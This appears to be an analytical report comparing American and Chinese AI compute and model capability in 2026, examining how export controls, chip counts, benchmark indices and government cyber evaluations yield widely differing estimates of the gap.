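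Remote access is nearly as hard to measure. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute. The newsletter's April estimate was above a third, but it has since rebuilt its model, so the drop does not show that renting declined. In December, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to renting and another fifth to smuggled chips.

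Analysts can easily count a rented chip twice. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Indonesia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips count towards the American total by ownership and the Chinese total by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers owners, including Chinese customers, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers use, but only by five American developers.

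Training leading models requires large clusters of connected chips, so only part of a country's total computing power is useful for it. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which raises the rented share from a fifth to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rest of China's supply includes smaller clusters and chips that run recommendation systems, surveillance and ordinary business software.

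A count of chips can be checked against an estimate of how many chips AI workloads require. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known source of chips and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article with the same title started from China's AI workloads instead. It estimated that serving users would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Because chips in service work only about 55% of the time, that requires 431,000, and training adds 128,000. The article then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, which again gave a total of 2.8 million.

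The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the result depends heavily on the share of chips in operation. The answer would have been 5.6 million if that share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%. The central figure also implies that four-fifths of the chips are in reserve, in transit or otherwise out of use, which is surprising in a country thought to be very short of them.

### Why the ratios run from 3 to 50

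CSIS's ratio of three compares numbers of chips, with 14.31 million for the United States and 4.59 million for China at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure is the sum of the parts listed in the article, though a heading there gives 4.8 million. CSIS projected both totals before the year ended. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled and rented chips but includes 1.9 million reduced-performance Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the main model, the H20, which has less than a sixth of an H200's processing power. At that rate, the 1.9 million chips would equal only about 300,000 H100s in processing power.

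Epoch AI's figures allow a comparison by performance for the same date. Its median estimate of smuggled compute was a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, so China had about 9% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025. Those companies alone therefore had about eight times as much as all of China, more than double the ratio measured in chips. The ratio also depends heavily on the amount of smuggling, ranging from under 6 to over 10 across Epoch's 90% range for smuggled compute.

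Public accounts of IFP's ratio of 16 differ on what it compares. ChinaTalk describes it as the top American labs having roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent. 80,000 Hours presents it as a ratio between the two countries, but that cannot be right if IFP's other numbers are correct. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on IFP's research, gives China's total in 2026 as 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Sixteen times that is 74 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia is adding 23 million this year. Google's chips, the largest other source in Epoch's recent data, reached 2 million in the third quarter. The world total is therefore probably nearer 50 million than 74 million, so the 16 must refer to leading labs.

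The ratio of American to Chinese compute can be higher between individual labs than between the two countries, because American compute is more concentrated in a few AI developers than Chinese compute is. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The highest ratios compare the compute each country adds in a year, not the total it has in use. For 2026, IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If the US government had allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, the ratio would have fallen below 4.

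| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, national totals, end of 2025 (projection) | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI | Performance of five US companies' chips and of all chips in China, end of 2025 | About 8 |
| ChinaTalk, on IFP's estimate | Performance available to leading labs, including rentals, 2026 | 16 |
| Epoch AI | Performance of Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | 26 |
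| IFP | Performance of newly obtained chips, 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31 |
| 80,000 Hours | Performance of all AI chips produced | About 50 |

The ratio between two countries' total computing power moves toward the ratio between the amounts they add in new chips. For example, one country might start the year with 8 units of compute and add 10, while its rival starts with 1. If the first country adds 31 times as much as its rival, the totals end the year at 18 and 1.3, and the ratio rises from 8 to nearly 14. If it adds only 4 times as much, they end at 18 and 3.5, and the ratio falls to about 5. A decision about one year's exports can therefore reverse the trend in the ratio, even if the existing stock is large.

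### Three kinds of hardware parity

Hardware parity can mean equal chips, equal largest clusters or equal national totals. A country could reach one of these without the others.

China is a long way from making chips equal to Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and the gap in performance per chip to reach about 17 times in 2027, the same figure McGuire had forecast. The main reason is manufacturing. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon in each package, but Nvidia is doing that too.

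For the largest clusters, the best public comparison is between data-centre sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that this is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. The difference in electrical power is less than sixfold. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt, so comparing the sites by power understates the gap in computing.

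Comparing when American and Chinese sites reached similar sizes gives the lag in years. Huawei's Horinger campus reached its current size in August 2026. Epoch AI records a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and another site, Colossus 1, with 100,000 a few weeks later. Horinger is therefore about two years behind the record for a single site. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The American record had passed that size by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years. However, Horinger may not be the largest cluster in China, and Chinese companies rent bigger ones abroad. According to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch's data, about 700,000 H100-equivalents come into service between January and October 2026 at sites in Malaysia and Indonesia that probably have Chinese tenants.

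Imported chips could bring China close to parity with the United States in clusters, even without parity in chips. IFP calculated that with H200s, Chinese labs could build systems that perform about as well as the top American ones but cost roughly 50% more. In McGuire's example, Nvidia sells China three million H200s and four Chinese companies share them equally. Each could then build a data centre three times as powerful as the world's largest in December 2025. But the largest clusters keep growing, and less than a year later such a data centre would have only about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2.

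### Can one concentrated lab make up for a smaller total?

CSIS argues for watching whether China can bring together enough chips for at least one lab to match the best American models, rather than watching national totals. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, which requires enough weapons but not as many as a rival has. CSIS judged that China could probably build a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and later expand it to several hundred thousand.

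The prediction about building was sound. Ascend chips are weaker than H100s, so Horinger must have more than 81,000 of them, perhaps 100,000 or more, to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents. But the computing power of the largest American site meanwhile doubled every seven months, so a cluster of that size is no longer near the frontier.

The same growth means that concentrating chips to match the largest cluster would take a larger share of China's compute each year. A Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would now take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the 4.6 million that IFP attributes to China. If the size of the largest cluster keeps doubling every seven months, matching it a year from now would take about 3.8 million. IFP forecast that China would have 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. The cluster would use 43% of that total, or 63% of what remained if the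 November 2026 rule ended all the rentals. CSIS itself expects the strategy to fail in the long run, once a single frontier model requires millions of chips.

Heim replies that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run, just as a manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product but cannot make it in quantity. Labs also need compute for experiments before the main run and to serve customers afterward. ChinaTalk estimates that in China, serving users takes more than three times as many chips as training does. Assembling one giant cluster would therefore take chips away from other labs and paying customers, unless most of China's chips are idle, as the same estimate assumed.

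Recent statements by Chinese companies suggest that they have little spare computing power. After the United States restricted overseas rentals in November, Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times. The head of Alibaba had also warned of a growing shortage. Tencent and Alibaba are two of the richest technology companies in China, and smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips in reserve.

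On this evidence, CSIS is right that a low national total of computing power does not prevent a country from training one very good model at a given time. The total matters more for how many models the country can develop, how many people can use them, and how long it can keep matching a rival whose clusters are growing.

### Writing a gap into law

Some proposals would make a hardware gap a legal standard. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed a rolling technical threshold, which would tie the chips American companies may sell to China to those China can already make in quantity. A congressional committee has also recommended the SCALE Act and the Remote Access Security Act to close legal routes to American chips and cloud computing.

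The effect of a rolling threshold depends on what it is tied to. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. A limit just above that would be well below the 21,000 that the bureau has accepted for case-by-case review since January 2026, and would exclude the H200. But Huawei aims to quadruple the 950's performance by late 2028. If it succeeds, the limit would rise to about 32,000, twice the TPP of an H200. Such a threshold prevents American exports from giving China much better chips than its own, but it doesn't fix the size of the American lead, because the limit follows Huawei's progress and not Nvidia's.

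A limit on each chip also doesn't restrict how many chips China can get. In McGuire's example, three million H200s would have given China more new compute in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Congress could instead cap China's total compute, for example at a tenth of America's, but then officials would have to agree on what that total is. At the end of 2025, the five American companies in Epoch AI's data owned about 16 million H100-equivalents, so a tenth would have been 1.6 million. China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, depending on how much smuggling one assumes, so nobody could have been certain whether it was over the cap.

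### What a ratio is worth in months

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, forecasts the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. Its two main scenarios differ in American policy. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio in 2027 is 12, compared with 6 without these measures. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and channels Chinese demand for remote access through the large American cloud companies, and the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and then declines.

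By 2030 the results also depend on how many chips China makes:

| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement multiplies the 2030 ratio by 3.4 if Chinese output grows slowly but by only 1.7 if it grows fast. Epoch AI's forecasts for memory and chip performance suggest that slow growth is more likely. Comparing the figures down each column assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese output, although controls may give China a reason to build up its chip industry. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent course between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

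Ratios like these are easier to compare with the lag between models if they are in months. IFP, as ChinaTalk reports, estimated from past trends that a compute ratio of 16 should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

| Compute ratio | Months |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 9.1 |
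| 12 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 13.0 |
| 17 | 13.3 |

By this conversion, the strict policy extends the lead by a little over three months in 2027 because it raises the ratio from 6 to 12. In 2030, the lead is nearly six months longer under the strict policy than under the transactional policy if Chinese chip output grows slowly, and a little over two months longer if it grows fast.

These figures combine two sources that measure different things. IFP's 13 months come from a ratio between leading labs, whereas Rhodium Group compares a country's installed compute with what another country's firms can use. The conversion also assumes that a doubling is always worth the same number of months. By the lag formula given earlier, 13 months for a ratio of 16 implies progress equivalent to multiplying compute by 13 each year. McGuire puts growth in the compute of frontier training runs at 4.2-fold a year, so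 better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about three. If progress has since accelerated, each doubling is worth less than 3.25 months. The 13 months are also a prediction from compute alone. The actual lag between models is about half as long, which IFP attributes to distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.

ChinaTalk uses months in another sense when it says the November rule on rentals could gain the United States six months. It is measuring compute delay, which is how much later Chinese firms reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. In its model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the rule would have to stop a little over half of the rentals to cause a six-month delay.

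Suppose instead that China lost all its rented compute at once, a third of what it can use for frontier training. The ratio would rise by half, which equals about two months of capability by the table's conversion. If China's remaining compute nearly doubled each year, as IFP expected of the total, it would need seven or eight months to recover its previous level. The compute delay is longer than the capability loss because Chinese compute grows much more slowly than the 13-fold annual rate implied by the conversion.

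## Measuring the gap between the best models

Compute ratios can only predict a lead in AI models, so analysts have to test the models to measure it. Those who did so in 2026 published gaps ranging from five weeks to ten months, or from 2.7% to 17%. Much of the variation comes from which tests they chose and how they converted scores into a gap.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can compare all the models of the past few years. Nearly all 2023 models would have failed a benchmark hard enough to separate this year's models, and current models get almost full marks on 2023 benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

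The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this problem through item response theory, a method from psychological testing that can compare students who answered different questions. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability belongs to the model, and difficulty and slope belong to the benchmark. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Three invented benchmarks show what this means for two models whose abilities are ten points apart:

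| Benchmark | Model with ability 150 | Model with ability 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 150, slope 0.2 | 50% | 88% |
| Difficulty 130, slope 0.2 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Difficulty 150, slope 0.05 | 50% | 62% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 38 percentage points on the first benchmark. The gap is less than 2 points on the second, which is too easy, and 12 points on the third, which separates models poorly.

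Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best reproduce all the benchmark results it has collected. Models that took both old and new benchmarks link the two, so a model can have an index score even if it missed many of the tests. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's own version of the index, in which GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. The ability of Claude 3 Opus implies a score slightly below 50% on GPQA Diamond, and its actual score was 50.4%.

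The index has no true zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. On Epoch's version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This assumption works well if models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and everything else. If a model is much better at some subjects than at others, its score depends on which benchmarks testers ran.

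### The average of seven months

The most widely used estimate of the gap comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The lag varies partly because of when models are released. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 in Epoch's data. The most recent American record it matched or beat was the 144.0 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set in late March, so the lag was four months. Leading Chinese models released in September, November and December scored no higher, between 144.6 and 145.3, so by the end of the year the lag had grown to nine months. In late January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4, an American model from the previous July, on Epoch's recalculated scores. That brought the lag back below seven months.

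The lag follows a sawtooth pattern. It grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. An analyst comparing July with December 2025 could have reported that the American lead had doubled, and one comparing December with the end of January could have reported that China was catching up fast.

Measurement error adds to this. In the December 2025 data, Epoch's interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 148.8 to 157.2. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals about seven months of progress, as much as the average gap between the two countries.

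A more recent figure has circulated in a misleading form. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report as finding a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The source is apparently Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a separate Epoch index of cyber skills. On that index, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Because this result concerns hacking and open-weight models, it does not update the general comparison between China and the United States. The lag of up to nine months in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection that starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and assumes that tighter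 restrictions will slow Chinese developers.

### Where 2.7% comes from

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as saying that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%.

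The 2.7% gap comes from ratings on Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

In such a system only differences between ratings have a meaning. The formula for the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is:

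share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a difference of 39 points, users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, that share would stay the same, but the ratings would differ by 8.4%.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models on a similar scale, but bases the ratings on success at tasks instead of users' votes. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. Stanford's arithmetic would misleadingly put the gap at 58%.

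Arena's 56% is still evidence that the two countries' best models are close in ordinary use. But people who ask everyday questions often get a correct answer from both models and then choose by style or length, so their votes are weak evidence of which model could do harder work.

Epoch AI and Stanford disagree less about early 2025 than it appears from their summaries. Stanford reports that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model that February, while Epoch puts American models ahead throughout. But Epoch scored R1 at 139.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, at 141.0, and the error ranges of the two scores mostly overlap.

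Other percentages are no easier to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The same month, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Claude Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2, then the best Chinese model, on an average of benchmarks. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, again the lowest on record. Placed in date order, the headline figures would suggest that the gap more than doubled between March and June and halved by October, although no single measure moved that way.

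### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored between two Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, launched seven weeks earlier, and Fable 5, launched five weeks earlier. K3 therefore lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, compared with about five months on the ECI.

The two indices weight their tests differently. Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights by hand, and scaling01 calculates that 58% of the weight goes to short programming problems and to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Its index is therefore a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. The ECI uses a statistical model that accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models.

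Moonshot's own announcement made Kimi K3 look even stronger. On the 35 benchmarks it reported, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the benchmarks tested vision, twelve agent tasks and eight programming. None tested cyber skills or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Kimi K3 also reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, a first for a Chinese model.

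A small difference in score produces a large difference in the estimated lag. Before Epoch had tested Kimi K3, scaling01 converted the model's Artificial Analysis score into an ECI score using the past relationship between the two indices. The result was 158.3, which is 2.8 points above the preliminary direct score. At the current pace, that difference corresponds to about 2.4 months, most of the difference between the two lags. Epoch's later score is only one point below the converted one. Kimi K3 was a strong model by any of these estimates, but people described it as either level with the frontier or nearly half a year behind because of a difference of a couple of points.

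### What the government cyber tests found

A week after the release, the British and American governments published the results of joint tests of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Partial progress, such as causing a crash, earns partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the American models gained full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

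The second test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most capable models completed it in six and seven.

The testers called the results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they also didn't name the American models. The choice of models greatly affects the measured gap. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. The runs are not perfectly comparable, since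 GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one and 24.4% in the later one. Even so, Kimi K3's 32.2% is much closer to Opus 4.8's score than to those of the leading models.

The American models ran without the safeguards that block dangerous requests from the public in both sets of tests. The results therefore fairly measure what the developers or their government could do, but ordinary customers would get less help. The Decoder suggests that these safeguards may also explain Kimi K3's uneven profile, if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

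The gap on ExploitBench soon looked smaller. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can detect vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, 84.5% to 83.8%. These are the developer's own figures, so they don't prove that China nearly halved the ExploitBench gap in a few weeks, but they suggest that Kimi K3's score understated the best cyber skills Chinese developers could achieve that summer.

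The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also measured the lag in cyber skills over a longer period. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models in the 2026 tests were Chinese. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even at release, so the four-to-seven-month range understates DeepSeek's lag.

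CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the British one. CAISI rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

The gap narrowed from between six and ten months to between four and seven, which is good evidence that followers were reaching older levels of skill sooner. It is weaker evidence of how long they will take to reach the current level. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 at best, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber skills that UK AISI had seen. A gap measured by how long followers took to match earlier models won't reflect that jump until a follower matches it. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

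### Choosing tests and training for them

The measured gap between models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

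Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found the same pattern across several Chinese models. Hindustan Times reports that they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Tveit Ihle says this is because Chinese labs "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. Developers can train on published questions or very similar material, which raises scores faster than ability.

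American developers also buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind, a practice that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes as common in the industry in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). This distorts the measured gap only if one side does more of it. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because its share price responds to them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* goes further and treats an open model's benchmark results as a ceiling on its quality, since nearly everything else about such a model tends to be worse. Its estimate of the gap for GLM-5.2, four to seven months by date of public release, is therefore generous to the model.

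One weakness of private tests is that outsiders cannot check them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and contrasts its chart, in which the American lead grows, with one from Artificial Analysis in which the lead stays roughly constant. The Norwegian result makes bias a less likely explanation for the eight-month gap, because a researcher outside the US government got a similar number, but it doesn't settle whether the gap was growing.

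Scores also have an upper limit. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so these tests could hardly have shown an American lead even if there was a large one. It helps to compare the odds of a correct answer instead of percentages. On GPQA Diamond, the two models scored 90% and 96%, or odds of 9 to 1 and 24 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. On a set of hacking puzzles, they scored 32% and 71%, a ratio of 5.2. The second gap is more than six times the first in percentage points but only about twice as large by the ratio of odds. But near the limit, a few faulty questions or lucky answers can change the odds a lot, and converting scores to odds doesn't correct for that.

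### Release dates and models held back

Estimates of the lag in months usually compare public release dates. Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If the American company waits two months and the Chinese one a week, a seven-month lag between releases means that the Chinese company finished its model nearly nine months after the American one. Chinese developers also keep improving their models while American developers run safety tests.

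A constant delay affects the size of the lag but not its trend. The trend becomes misleading when the delay changes. If American companies started holding their models for four months before release instead of two, the public lag would fall by two months even though neither country had got better or worse at building models.

Some models are released only to selected users or not at all. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected users in April 2026, and scaling01 suspected that by July both OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models and were withholding them. Governments can also restrict access. According to Hindustan Times, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic responded by turning it off for everyone. An index of publicly available models would have shown the gap narrowing suddenly that day.

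Which date to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The release date is the right one for customers and for companies defending themselves against hackers, because they need to know what people can use now. A government that wants to know how far ahead its own developers are should count from the day a model is finished, but only the developers know that date.

### The cost of a result

Most indices rank models by their best results, whatever the price. On the Artificial Analysis index of August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the average cost per task at $0.84 for Kimi K3, $0.68 for GLM-5.3 and $2.34 for Opus 5. UK AISI found larger differences with older models. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

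A model that is cheap to run can make up for some lack of skill through repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best American models. An index that compared models on equal budgets would therefore show a narrower gap for tasks where failure is harmless. The simulated network had no defenders, but on a real one, nine failed attacks might well expose the attacker.

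A model can have a low price and still need a lot of computing power, because companies choose their own profit margins. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 judges that it reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. High computing needs limit how many copies of a model a country short of chips can run at once, and neither the ECI nor the Artificial Analysis index accounts for this.

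### When the index itself changes

By late November 2026, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had grown from three points to 18. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, had 47. Artificial Analysis had revised its method between the two measurements, and Chinese models did worse on the added benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware. One of these benchmarks tested how often models make things up. It subtracts points for false answers but not for declining to answer, so scores can be negative, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*.

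The figures show that the revision had a large effect. Kimi K3 scored 60 points in August, and its successor scored 47 in November. Unless Moonshot's new model is worse than the old one, the revision took at least 13 points off the Chinese score. It may also have lowered American scores, with better models making up the loss. Without revised scores for the old models, nobody can tell how much of the 15-point change came from progress in the United States.

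CAISI's estimates have a smaller version of the same problem. In the spring, they put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. They then put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with a six-month-old American model. The list of tests in the second evaluation omitted ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. This omission may explain some of the apparent narrowing.

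### What it would take to show a widening

American models lead on almost every measure. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, even though commentators kept describing China as catching up. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, and only some of the measures can help.

| Measure | Gap in 2026 | Value for judging a trend |
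|---|---|---|
| Developers' own benchmarks | 2 months (DeepSeek V4) | Poor: developers choose the tests |
| Arena ratings | 39 points | Limited: use points, and treat them as users' preferences |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3 points in August, 18 in November | Good only within one version of the index |
| ECI | About 5 months (Kimi K3) | Good if Epoch recalculates old and new scores together |
| CAISI's rating | 8 months (DeepSeek V4), 6 months (GLM-5.2) | Good while the list of tests stays the same |
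| UK AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | Good, for cyber skills only |

The best evidence that the gap is widening would be a growing lag on both the ECI and private tests. If the lag grew only on public tests, the reason could be a change in how developers train for them.

A single release can change a trend considerably. scaling01 found that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18 without it. Analysts should check that a claimed widening gap still appears when any one model is removed.

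A rough calculation shows how many releases a reliable claim would need. The 90% range for Kimi K3's ECI score was five points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5 points, or 1.3 months of progress. The American model it is compared with has a similar error, and irregular release dates add to both. A standard deviation of two months for each measured lag is a reasonable guess, and three months is possible. Suppose an analyst measures the lag each time a Chinese developer sets a new national record, and compares the average for one period with the average for the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 95% confidence level, the analyst needs this many records in each period:

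number of records = 15.7 × (standard deviation / change in lag)²

| Real change in the lag | Records per period, standard deviation 2 months | Records per period, standard deviation 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63 | 142 |
| 2 months | 16 | 36 |
| 3 months | 7 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |

If the earlier average were known exactly, half as many records would be enough. But the formula treats the measurements as independent, although successive Chinese models are often compared with the same American ones, and it underestimates how many records are needed when the number is very small.

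In Epoch's data, Chinese developers set about five records in 2025 (two of them by a few hundredths of a point) and four in the first five months of 2026. Seven records would take about nine months at the faster pace and almost a year and a half at the slower one. The time since the last record also matters, because a country whose developers stop improving sets no records. This is how the lag reached nine months at the end of 2025.

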